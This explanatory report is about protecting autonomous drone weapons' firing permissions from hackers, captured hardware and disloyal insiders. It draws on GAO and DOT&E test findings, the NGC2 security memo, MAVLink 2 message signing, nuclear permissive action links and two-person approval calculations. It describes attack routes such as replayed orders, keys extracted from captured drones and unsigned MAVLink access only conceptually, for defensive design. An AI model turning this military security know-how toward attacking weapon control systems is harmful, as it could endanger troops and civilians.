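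The testers rarely needed much time or skill. Two people got into one weapon in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Some teams looked up default passwords on the internet. Weaknesses found in earlier tests often remained, and one programme had corrected only 1 of 20. Operators also missed intrusions. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. On another system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

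Some programme officials objected that the testers had received more information and access than a real enemy would get. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this objection. A determined adversary could spend months or years on an attack, but most tests last a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The extra information helps testers imitate such an adversary in the time they have.

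The tests also skipped some routes. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. The 2018 evidence is therefore much stronger for consoles and passwords than for suppliers.

The tests GAO described showed that people could get into weapons' computers and change data there, but it is unknown how often such access would have let them reach the firing permission. GAO withheld the names of the weapons and many details, and none of its published examples describes a team changing the rules for choosing targets. The weapons were still in development, so their owners had a chance to fix the flaws before fielding them.

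Contracts are part of the reason for such weaknesses. GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that programmes were doing or planning more cyber testing during development than earlier ones had. But contractors are responsible only for what the contract says. According to Defense Daily, GAO examined five programmes (a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile), and three had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the Pentagon awarded them. None of the five contracts included criteria for deciding whether the contractor had met such requirements. In the imaginary drone unit, the maintenance laptop might lack a log because nobody had asked for one.

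More recent results look better, though the sample is small. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face in combat. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, had passed. If the true rate were still 30 percent, a group of 12 would contain six or more passes about one time in eight, so the improvement could be luck. The assessments can also include physical attack and jamming, so the pass rate doesn't measure resistance to hacking alone.

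DOT&E also ran more than 70 cyber assessments that year, many of them during military exercises. Its red teams, which attack systems with the owners' consent, found it harder than before to get into networks and stay there. But in nine missions testing whether an intruder could get into secure buildings, teams found weaknesses at several sites that would have given the intruder access to the networks inside. The drone unit's planning computer would be exposed to such an intruder, because anyone with a drive can write to it.

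The routes through suppliers are still the least tested. DOT&E recommended that programmes assess the cybersecurity of their supply chains and of the "software factories" where developers build and release code. It was also still holding working groups on the methods and tools testers need to attack AI-enabled systems. Testers may therefore have no settled way to check whether someone has tampered with a unit's recognition model.

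DOT&E is now smaller. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered it to cut staff and drop any work that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work. GAO (2026) examined the effects in a report released on 30 June. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO also notes that DOT&E reduced the number of programmes on its oversight list in 2025. DOT&E counted 173 systems on the list at the end of that September.

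The auditors were also concerned about a fast-track process that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of programmes on that track. Drones that a service wants quickly are natural candidates for the track. If DOT&E looks at fewer of them, reported vulnerabilities could fall without the weapons becoming safer.

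### The Army's new command network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform is a much larger, real counterpart of the planning computer in the table. It is designed to share data among soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Defense Post reports that Anduril won a contract of nearly $100 million to develop the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

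On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes his judgement that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access", according to a Reuters report reproduced in The Sunday Guardian. Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, lists some of the problems: any authorised user had unrestricted access to the data, the platform kept no log of what users did, and several applications from other companies had serious vulnerabilities.

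The missing log matters for a firing permission, even though being able to see data isn't the same as being able to change it. If somebody changed a permitted area or a list of friendly positions, investigators would have trouble finding out who had done it and what else that person had changed. The owner might then have to ground every weapon that took data from the platform.

Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had mitigated the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems had been resolved within days or weeks and one application still needed work, according to Particle.news.

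These replies are consistent with the memo, because Palantir's platform is only one part of NGC2 and a prototype can improve quickly. The Army deserves some credit for finding the flaws before the platform went into general use, but the flaws were elementary, and soldiers were already using the system for live fire. Anduril's website described an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions.

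The published parts of the memo show how a command network could become a path to a weapon's firing permission, although they don't describe an existing path to any weapon's permission, and NGC2 is not itself an autonomous weapon. If the Army later lets software on a network like this assign targets to drones, an intruder on the network could reach far more weapons than an intruder at one console.

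### Incidents in the field

Attackers have also reached several of these routes outside tests, though no public account of the incidents below describes anyone changing a firing permission.

In October 2011 Wired reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely fly Predator and Reaper drones. Wired's sources said the program recorded the pilots' keystrokes. The Air Force said it was a different kind of program, one that steals login details, and that it was on a support network separate from the flight controls. It also said pilots never lost control of an aircraft. The Air Force had found the malware on portable hard drives that the base used to move data between systems.

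Even by the Air Force's account, approved drives carried ordinary malware onto a military network that wasn't connected to the internet. The drone unit's planning computer could be infected the same way. But stealing a login is still several steps away from changing what a weapon may attack, and there is no public evidence that the malware's author was targeting drones.

Two months later Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications and fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Outside experts disagreed about whether Iran could have done what the engineer described, and there is no public proof of either account.

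The engineer's account describes spoofing, because the drone's settings stayed the same, while in the American account nobody attacked the drone at all. Either way, Iran got the hardware and whatever data the drone still held. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that the Israeli air force described as a copy of the RQ-170. Copying an airframe doesn't require breaking into its software, so the episode is better evidence that an enemy can obtain a drone than that it can then control others of its type.

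The case closest to a takeover of many drones dates from July 2025. Russian forces use large numbers of commercial drones from the Chinese company DJI, and a group of Russian developers supplies modified firmware, the basic software that runs a drone, to adapt them for war. That month the developers said unknown hackers had broken into the servers that distribute the firmware and shown false messages on the terminals operators use to install it.

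An attacker who controlled such servers could potentially send altered firmware to many drones, much as a bad software update could reach every drone of the imaginary unit's type. There is no public evidence that this happened, but most of what outsiders know comes from the developers, who had an interest in reassuring their users. People fly most of these drones by hand, so the firmware didn't decide whom to attack.

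### No confirmed takeover

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone reconfiguring an autonomous weapon to attack its own side. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed allied aircrew without any tampering, and the incidents at Creech, in Iran and on the Russian servers involved no known change to a firing permission.

The lack of publicly known takeovers is weak evidence that they are impossible. Until recently, few weapons could choose their own targets, so attackers had few opportunities. A military that suffered a takeover would also have good reasons to keep it secret, because announcing it would show the enemy that the attack had worked and might make its troops afraid of their own weapons.

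Testers have taken over operators' terminals, and hackers have reportedly broken into a server that distributes drone firmware. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a full attack on a fielded autonomous weapon, from the first break-in to a shot at friendly forces. The lack of such cases fits Maschmeyer's view that precise control over somebody else's system is hard to get and keep.

A takeover might also go unrecognised. In one test that GAO reviewed, the testers rebooted a weapon system, which briefly put it out of action. The operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no apparent reason.

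## Authenticating and limiting commands that change the permission

In the hypothetical drone unit, an enemy who captures one drone gets the radio key that can change the weapons control status of all the others. The unit still needs to send such orders mid-flight, but the drones could check much more before executing them.

### One order, step by step

Suppose that at 01:00 enemy vehicles start crossing the river at the northern end of the strip, and the commander wants the ten drones there to go from weapons tight to weapons free. A secure order states the new status, lists the ten drones, confines the change to the northernmost two kilometres, expires at 01:40 and has a higher serial number than any earlier order. The commander's terminal adds a digital signature, computed from the whole message with a private key that nobody else holds.

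Each drone then checks the order before it changes anything:

1. The signature must match both the message and the commander's public key, which the unit loaded before take-off.
2. The commander must have the authority to make this kind of change.
3. The drone must be on the list of recipients.
4. The serial number must be higher than the last one the drone accepted.
5. The expiry time must still lie ahead.
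6. The new setting must stay within limits that the drone's makers fixed.

If the order fails any check, the drone keeps its old settings and reports the refusal.

The serial number blocks replay, in which an enemy records a genuine order and transmits it again later. If an enemy replays Monday's weapons-free order on Tuesday, the drone rejects it because the number is out of date, even though the signature is still valid. The drone has to keep the last number in permanent memory so that a restart doesn't erase it. The expiry time protects against recordings of orders that the drone never received. If an enemy jams an order at 01:00 and plays a recording of it at 03:00, the number is still new to the drone, but the drone rejects the order because it expired at 01:40.

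*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype for the Portuguese Army that works in much this way. It controls which ground station may command an unmanned vehicle and which commands that station may send. An offline authority certifies the identity of each participant. A tactical commander then signs a credential that names two participants, lists the operations one may request from the other, and gives issue and expiry times. The receiver checks the signature, names and times, confirms that the commander hasn't revoked the credential, and compares every later message with the list of permitted operations.

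If each ground station holds a credential that lists its powers, a captured station can use only those powers, and only until the credential expires or the commander revokes it. Encrypted military radios keep outsiders off the network, but they can't stop a captured station from sending orders beyond its authority.

Rebolo and colleagues tested the prototype on four computers, one of which stood in for the vehicle. Revoking one station's access and connecting another took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi. It took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when a tactical radio carried the commander's orders, not counting the time a person needs to press the buttons. Opening a new connection between the commander and a ground station by radio took about 16 seconds, so a unit would want to open it before the fighting starts.

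The design assumes that nobody compromises the commander's terminal or the authority that issues the certificates. Rebolo and colleagues acknowledge that the commander is a single point of failure and suggest letting subordinates sign credentials within set bounds. That would help if the commander could not be reached, but it would also give an attacker more keys to steal, unless the drones required approval from two people.

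### What one captured drone gives away

The unit's radio key is symmetric, so the same secret both creates and checks the proof of an order's origin. Anyone who extracts the key from a drone can therefore forge orders. The unit has two alternatives.

| Arrangement | What each drone stores | What an enemy gains by capturing one | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key for the whole unit | The unit's key | The ability to send valid orders to the other 49 | The unit must replace the key on every drone after a capture |
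| A separate secret key for each drone | Its own key | The ability to pose as that drone in reports to the ground station | The ground station must guard 50 keys and send 50 versions of each order |
| Digital signatures | The commander's public key, and a private key for its own reports | The same as with separate secret keys | Longer messages, and one private key whose theft exposes every drone |

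Either alternative lowers the number of weapons in the harm formula, because an attacker who captures one weapon can command only that one instead of all 50. Neither helps much if the enemy captures the ground station where the unit creates its orders, since a station with 50 separate keys is as valuable to an attacker as one with a single shared key.

Using separate secret keys also slows orders on a poor radio link, because the sender must transmit a different version for each key. The tactical radios in the Portuguese tests carried at most about 5,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending 50 versions of a 100-byte order would take eight seconds, whereas one signed 200-byte broadcast would take about a third of a second.

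After a drone is captured, the unit still has to tell all the other participants to stop trusting it. In the Portuguese system, the authority issues a new list of revoked certificates. Each participant that receives the list passes it on and closes any connection with a participant on it. A drone that is out of contact won't receive the list, which is one reason to make every credential expire soon after it is issued.

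### Message signing in MAVLink 2

Small drones and their ground stations use the MAVLink protocol to exchange commands and data. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes MAVLink as the common operator interface of the main open-source autopilots, including PX4 and ArduPilot. MAVLink messages can set a drone's mission and its geofence, the boundary it must stay inside. On an armed drone with one of these autopilots, the geofence could help define the permitted area, although MAVLink wasn't designed for firing permissions.

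The first version of MAVLink had no authentication. Version 2 has optional signing, which adds 13 bytes to each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the layout:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 8 bits | The communication channel that carries the message |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | Time since 1 January 2015, in units of 10 microseconds |
| Signature | 48 bits | Proof that the sender had the secret key |

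The sender and receiver share a 32-byte key. To sign a message, the sender computes

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp)

where the plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number and that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. The receiver does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. Despite its name, this isn't a digital signature in the sense of the table above, because whoever can check it can also produce it.

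A 48-bit signature has about 281 trillion possible values. An attacker who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need almost 9,000 years on average to find the right one. The timestamp serves as the serial number. The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is older than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's clock.

In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested MAVLink signing on commands sent over a simulated 5G network. The encryption of the radio link ended at the base station, so an attacker in control of the station could rewrite a navigation command while the operator saw a normal connection. Encrypting the next stretch of the network didn't help, because the attacker changed the command before it got there. MAVLink signing blocked the altered commands because it runs all the way from the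 ground station to the drone. It caused no visible delay, with commands taking about 19 to 20 milliseconds with or without it. The tests used scripts in place of a real autopilot, but the result depends on where the checking happens, which would be the same on a real drone.

Signing also made the drone reject genuine commands from the ground station as too old when the researchers set the station's clock to 1 January 2020.

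Signing leaves several of the six checks undone. A valid signature shows that the sender has the key, but not that the sender is authorized to make a particular change. The signature block has no field for an expiry time or a permitted area, so a designer would have to put those in the command itself. Signing also doesn't encrypt the orders, so an eavesdropper can read them.

*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) criticises the scheme on the grounds that all devices in a network must share one key. However, MAVLink's specification lets a developer store several keys and use a different one for each connection, although its standard C and Python libraries allow only one key per link. A unit could therefore give each drone its own key and still follow the protocol.

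A drone's protection also depends on its autopilot. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, signing is off by default, and turning it on has no effect until someone installs a key. The key is stored on a memory card, where anyone holding the drone can read it. Most users switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, which prevents it from saving its latest timestamp. After a restart, the stored time usually falls back to the day the owner installed the key, which weakens protection against replay.

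Two versions of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* also conflict on how to replace a key. In one, the autopilot accepts a new key only through a USB cable. In the other, it accepts one over any link if the message is signed with the current key and the vehicle is disarmed. The second rule would let a unit replace 50 keys by radio, but anyone who had stolen the current key could also use it to install a new one.

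INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a March vulnerability notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of the lack of mandatory authentication at 9.3 out of 10. If message signing is off, anyone who can reach the drone's MAVLink interface can send it any message.

### Why loosening should be harder than tightening

The drone unit should let any operator on shift tighten the firing permission but require the commander's key to loosen it. A false tightening order stops a weapon from firing, while a false loosening order can lead it to kill its owner's troops. Tightening is also usually more urgent. An operator who sees a drone turning towards a friendly column has seconds to stop it and may not be able to find the commander in time.

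For this to work, the drone itself has to determine whether a change tightens or loosens its permission. One definition uses the set of situations in which the weapon may fire without asking. A change loosens the permission if it adds any situation to that set, and tightens it otherwise. Moving the permitted area a kilometre north therefore loosens the permission, even though the area stays the same size, because it adds new ground. Going back from hold to tight also loosens it, even though this only restores the commander's original order.

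Tightening orders still need a signature, because an enemy could otherwise disarm the drones just before an attack. Letting operators tighten the permission but only the commander loosen it makes this attack more attractive, since one stolen operator's key would be enough to disarm drones that only the commander could rearm. The unit can reduce the damage by letting each operator tighten only the ten drones on their own console. Adding a code to the friendly-force exclusion's list of valid IFF codes also counts as tightening, but adding an enemy's code would make the enemy's vehicles immune from the drones' fire. Adding or removing a code should therefore require the commander's key.

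Some weapons can change their own permission without an order, for instance by narrowing it after losing satellite navigation. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposed that in these cases the permission should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." If the full permission returned with the first good position reading, an enemy could switch it on and off with short bursts of jamming. Oktenli would make the weapon wait for sustained good evidence, independent confirmation or new input from an operator. The restored permission should also lapse if the target track or the software version changes before the shot.

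Oktenli reports no tests of the rule, and he argues that the waiting time has to differ between weapons. But engineers have long used the same principle. A thermostat that turned the heating on and off at the same temperature would switch constantly, so designers leave a gap between the two temperatures.

### Limits that nobody in the field can change

A signature doesn't help when the person signing makes a terrible mistake or works for the enemy, so there should be some limits that no one in the field, including the commander, can change.

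In a working paper, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) warned that removing the need for human approval from a weapon could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. If the weapon's owner always wants human approval, the makers can avoid this problem by leaving out the unsupervised mode, so that the weapon cannot fire without a signal from separate approval hardware.

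The patrol drone does need to fire without approval, so its fixed limits have to be different. Its makers could permanently cap the size of the permitted area and the duration of any permission. They could also fix the rule that it never fires on a vehicle that answers its IFF challenge correctly. The IFF codes must stay changeable because the unit replaces them every day. The drone should not fire when its code list is empty, so that an attacker can't defeat the rule by deleting the codes.

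The makers could also cap the weapons control status by location. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article, argues that the most permissive statuses should be available to autonomous weapons only where targets are easy to tell apart. It suggests that weapons free might be defensible for warships in the Taiwan Strait, but that a human should authorise each engagement in the streets of Tehran. The article presents this as doctrine for commanders, but a drone could also store a map of places where it never goes above weapons hold, whatever order it receives.

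A drawback of fixed limits is that the makers can't foresee every battle. If the enemy occupies a town on that map, the unit has to either send its drones back to a depot to have the limits changed or fight there without the drones. The limits also depend on secure updates, because anyone who can alter the software that applies them can change or remove them.

### The coded locks on nuclear weapons

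The best-known system for stopping weapons from firing without authorization grew out of American worries about nuclear weapons in Europe. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many of them with NATO forces, including those of its allies. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, President Kennedy and his national security adviser halted further deliveries until plans for locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might fire one while psychotic.

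In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for the locks, from easiest to hardest: stopping a psychotic individual, satisfying the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably achieve the first aim and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

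These locks became known as permissive action links, or PALs. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reconstructs how they work from public sources, since much of the design is secret. A PAL sits inside the weapon, behind a tamper-resistant barrier, and blocks something every detonation needs until it receives the right code. Taking the device apart shouldn't reveal the code. Different groups of weapons have different codes, and a weapon disables itself permanently after too many wrong codes.

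This last feature allows the codes to be short. A declassified list on the website The President and the Bomb includes early locks with a single four-digit code and a later type that any one of six six-digit codes would unlock. Six digits give only a million combinations, which a computer could try almost at once if nothing stopped it. But a thief limited to five tries at a single six-digit code would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it.

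The military strongly opposed PALs at first, according to Bellovin. Officers resented the suggestion that the country couldn't trust them, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. They eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons could be kept close to the front, where Soviet forces might overrun them. Installation was slow. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL, and in 1981 half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks.

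### Eight zeros

Minuteman, the nuclear missile that the United States keeps in underground silos, had a different kind of lock. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that a PAL is part of the bomb, whereas Minuteman had a "use control system" that governed the missile's launch.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that until 1977 the code for unlocking the missiles was eight zeros and that all the crews knew it. The Pentagon denied this, telling Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

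Blair (2015) responded with evidence from the Air Force's own documents. In the 1973 manual, the normal position of the eight code switches was 00000000. The launch checklist had a step for turning the switch that unlocked the missiles, but none for entering a code. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, replaced the panels, and from then on crews had to wait for a code that came with the launch order. According to the command's official history for that year, it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, so it had to take the unlocking code out of the launch centre.

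The manual describes the zeros as the setting "under normal conditions", which leaves some room to argue that they were only a resting position. Blair's statement that the digits stayed at zero during a launch relies partly on his and other crew members' memories. But the official history supports his more important point, that the code was already in the launch centre before 1977, whatever its digits were, so it did little to stop a crew that wanted to launch without orders. The main obstacle to such a launch was that two people had to act together.

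Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, attributes the zeros partly to the need to have the missiles ready at all times and partly to politics, because senior generals disliked Kennedy and took the order for locks as a sign of his distrust. Sonaglio and colleagues note that some drone deployments similarly do not use MAVLink signing, because drones and ground stations are easier to integrate without it. An inspector therefore has to check both whether a unit has locks and how it has set them.

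### What carries over to cheap drones

Bellovin advised computer security engineers to find the one path that every use of a system must take, and to block that path. On a drone, it is the final comparison between a target and the stored settings. The imaginary unit does badly by this standard because its mission files need a signature, but a technician's laptop can change any setting without one. Every route for changing a setting should lead through the same six checks. Two other features of PALs also apply to drones. Public keys keep the vital secret out of the weapon, and separate codes for separate groups limit how many weapons one stolen code can unlock.

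A drone should discard messages with wrong signatures rather than lock permanently after a few of them, as a nuclear bomb can after wrong codes. Someone who wants to enter codes into a bomb generally has to reach the bomb or its aircraft first, but anyone with a transmitter can send messages to a drone, so an enemy could use a permanent lock-out to disable a whole unit's drones remotely. A drone doesn't need the lock-out because its signatures are much harder to guess than a six-digit code.

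Armies also routinely lose drones over enemy territory, whereas nuclear weapons are kept under guard. Drones cost far less too, and tamper-resistant casings make less sense for a weapon whose computer costs a few hundred dollars. A drone's owner should therefore assume that the enemy will read everything inside it.

Replacing codes also becomes harder as the number of weapons grows. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reports that changing the codes of Minuteman missiles requires a visit to the launch facilities, which can take up to 20 hours. That is tolerable for a few hundred missiles in fixed locations. If connecting a cable and replacing a key took ten minutes per drone, a unit would need more than eight hours for 50 drones, and it might have to repeat the work after every capture. With digital signatures, the unit wouldn't need to replace keys after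 a capture, because the captured drone never held the commander's private key.

A nuclear weapon also stays locked until someone authorises its use, which is rare, so a PAL only has to protect a single decision. A patrol drone takes off with permission to fire, and its lock has to protect every later change to that permission, which its commander may make several times a night.

### When the order can't get through

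The generals' fear that locks would fail at the wrong moment was reasonable. Historians of nuclear strategy call the underlying problem the "always-never dilemma". Leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be available even in the worst conditions, but never to go off by accident or without authority, according to a Carnegie Endowment chapter on cyber conflict. A task force feared that an enemy might destroy the weapons in Europe before anyone could authorise their use, because NATO's communications were so vulnerable, according to a National Security Archive document from the early 1960s.

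For drones, the objection is weaker than it first appears, because a lock on changes doesn't stop a weapon from firing under the permission it already has. If the enemy jams the radio link at 01:00, the patrol drone can keep attacking enemy vehicles in the strip until 04:00. The lock is a problem only when forces need a wider permission than the commander gave before take-off.

A commander who expects this can sign the wider permission in advance. Wiesner's memo included a nuclear version of this idea. Headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field and return to the old state of readiness. Unlike a combination the custodian has learned, a signed permission can expire. If the commander expects a crossing in the north, the drones could take off with an order that allows weapons free there from 01:00 to 02:00 and then returns them to weapons tight.

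The difficult choice is how long such a permission should last. Suppose it lasts an hour and the ground station renews it every 30 minutes. When jamming starts, the drone has between 30 and 60 minutes left, so if the jamming lasts three hours, the drone will be without its wider permission for at least two hours. If the permission lasts four hours and the station renews it every hour, the drone keeps it throughout the same jamming. But the commander can't withdraw a permission while the link is down. If the wider permission turns out to be a mistake, or an attacker sent it with a stolen key, it could stay in force for up to four hours.

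Expiry also depends on the drone's clock. MAVLink's specification advises drones without a reliable clock to get the time from GPS, and to use the later of that time and the last time they stored. An enemy who fakes the GPS signal therefore can't set the clock back to revive an expired permission. But the enemy could set it forward, which would end a valid permission early and make the drone reject genuine orders as old. For permissions that last a few hours, a timer that starts at take-off would be safer.

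Some critics would say that any permission that narrows under jamming rewards the enemy for jamming. Oktenli replied that keeping full permission when the evidence is bad "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He would let each weapon keep a minimum set of actions under jamming, such as navigating, tracking a target and returning to a set area. It might also attack certain targets that several independent onboard sensors can confirm.

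This works well for the patrol drone, whose owner loses little if it holds its fire for an hour while soldiers guard the crossing. It works less well for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where holding fire for a few seconds could sink the ship. The ship's owner might reasonably give the defences a permission that lasts for days, provided that fixed limits allow them to fire only at fast objects heading for the ship.

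## Guarding against insiders and suppliers

Digital signatures keep out people who have no right to change a firing permission. They do much less against people who have that right.

Suppose the enemy bribes a planner in the drone unit. The planner redraws the permitted area to include the west bank, where the company in model A vehicles has parked with its transponders off. The operator on shift doesn't notice, and the ground station signs the mission file. If the larger area is still within the limits the makers fixed, the file passes every check and the drones accept it.

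A thief with a stolen key could do the same things as a disloyal planner, but the unit can revoke the key once it learns of the theft. It can stop the planner only after someone suspects a colleague.

### Who the insiders are

The people with legitimate access to the patrol drones could misuse it in different ways.

| Insider | Legitimate access | Possible misuse | A check that could still work |
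|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Enters the settings for each patrol | Adds friendly ground to the permitted area | A second person approves every loosening change |
| Maintainer | Opens the drones and loads the IFF codes | Overwrites stored settings without a signed order | Two technicians work together, and somebody else compares the settings with the approved ones before take-off |
| Developer | Writes the program that applies the settings | Hides a condition under which the drone skips the area check | Another developer reviews the code, and a separate team holds the key that signs releases |
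| Supplier | Provides a component, such as the recognition model, and its updates | Ships a version that behaves differently from the one the military ordered | The military tests each version and decides when to install it |
| Senior commander | Decides what the permission should be | Orders an attack on friendly forces | Somebody outside the commander's chain of command has to agree |

Maintainers often have more access than their rank suggests. Edward Snowden was a contractor who administered computers at the US National Security Agency, and he copied a vast number of its secret files before leaking them in 2013. In response, the agency's director introduced a two-person rule for system administrators.

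A supplier is harder to classify because it is a company. It may act on an announced policy or under pressure from its own government, or it may have a disloyal employee its managers don't know about.

### Armed insiders in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, members of the Afghan army and police repeatedly shot the foreign troops who were training them and fighting beside them. The Long War Journal, an American website, counted 44 such attacks in 2012, the worst year. The attacks killed 61 members of the coalition, about 15 percent of its deaths that year.

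The Afghan forces then had roughly 340,000 members, or about 8,000 for every attack. A very small share of insiders therefore caused about one in seven coalition deaths. In August 2012 the coalition's commander, General John Allen, attributed about a quarter of the attacks to the Taliban, through infiltrators or pressure on serving soldiers. Many of the others seem to have come from personal anger or quarrels.

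The coalition tightened its vetting of recruits and appointed "guardian angels", armed soldiers who watched over their colleagues when Afghans were present. In September 2012 it also restricted joint operations by small units. Attacks fell by more than half the next year, but the coalition was also handing over the fighting to Afghan forces and had fewer troops beside them, so it is hard to say how much the precautions helped.

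These figures show that armed insiders are a real threat but are a poor guide to how often somebody would sabotage a drone. The Afghan forces had grown very quickly during a civil war, and the victims were foreigners. An angry soldier could pick up a rifle and fire within seconds, whereas changing a firing permission takes some knowledge and usually some planning, which gives the person time to calm down. The figures also leave out insiders who passed information to the enemy but never fired a shot.

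The comparison understates the danger in another way. The attacks of 2012 killed an average of 1.4 coalition members each, because a gunman can shoot only people near him, and they shoot back. In the worked example of a takeover, 50 drones hit 45 friendly targets in six minutes. An insider who could loosen the firing permissions of all 50 drones would need far less courage than the Afghan gunmen and might hope to escape notice.

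### Screening people

Armies already screen people for sensitive posts. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program examines the health, conduct and judgement of people who work with nuclear weapons and removes those who give cause for doubt. The screening continues after appointment, which matters because debts, grievances and threats to a family may arise years after a background check.

Screening still misses people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. Screening is also little help in predicting whether a loyal person will later be coerced, for example by the kidnapping of their child. The unit should therefore arrange its work so that one compromised person isn't enough for a takeover.

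### Two signatures

Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. The planner who draws a permitted area shouldn't also approve it, and the technician who repairs a drone shouldn't also certify its settings. The administrator who keeps the list of approvers shouldn't be able to change it alone, since they might invent a second approver.

Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single decision. Two people with different keys would each sign a loosening order, and each drone would check both signatures. The check has to happen on the drone. If a server at headquarters collects the approvals and sends out an order with one signature, whoever controls the server can leave out the second person. Tightening orders should still need only one signature.

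Suppose that 20 people in the unit may approve loosening changes and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, meaning willing or forced to work for the enemy. These figures are illustrative. If any one of the 20 can approve a change alone, the chance that the enemy has somebody who can do it is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent.

If a change needs any two of the twenty people, the enemy needs at least two of them to be compromised. Twenty people form 190 possible pairs, and the chance that both people in a given pair are compromised is one in a million, provided that one person's compromise doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that the enemy has at least two compromised people is therefore about 0.02 percent.

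A smaller group gives the enemy fewer pairs of approvers to target, but its members may be asleep or out of contact. The table is based on an assumed 95 percent chance that the unit can reach each approver.

| Who must approve | Chance that compromised people can approve a change | Chance that the unit can get approval when it needs it |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 0.1% | 95% |
| Two named people, both of them | 0.0001% | 90.25% |
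| Any two of three named people | 0.0003% | 99.3% |
| Any one of 20 | 2% | Almost 100% |
| Any two of 20 | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

With two named approvers, a commander who needs a wider permission fails to get it about one time in ten. Adding a third person and accepting any two approvals cuts the failure rate to about one in 140. It also triples the chance of a corrupt approval, but only to three in a million. For this unit, requiring approval from any two of three people looks like the best trade-off.

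Better screening reduces risk by a larger proportion when a change needs two people. If it halved each person's chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of 20 people is compromised would fall by half, to about 1 percent, but the chance that at least two are compromised would fall by three quarters.

### Collusion, coercion and inattention

People who work together are seldom as independent as this calculation assumes. They share friends, grievances and barracks, and a spy who has recruited one of them can use that person to reach the rest. Suppose that a compromised approver has a 10 percent chance of bringing in a second. The chance that the enemy has two of the 20 then rises tenfold, from 0.02 percent to about 0.2 percent, which is still a tenth of the risk when one approver is enough.

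Coercion can destroy the independence of the two approvers. If enemy soldiers capture a command post where both approvers sit, they have both keys and can coerce both people. Malware on a terminal that the approvers share has a similar effect, because it can display a harmless order while they sign a different one.

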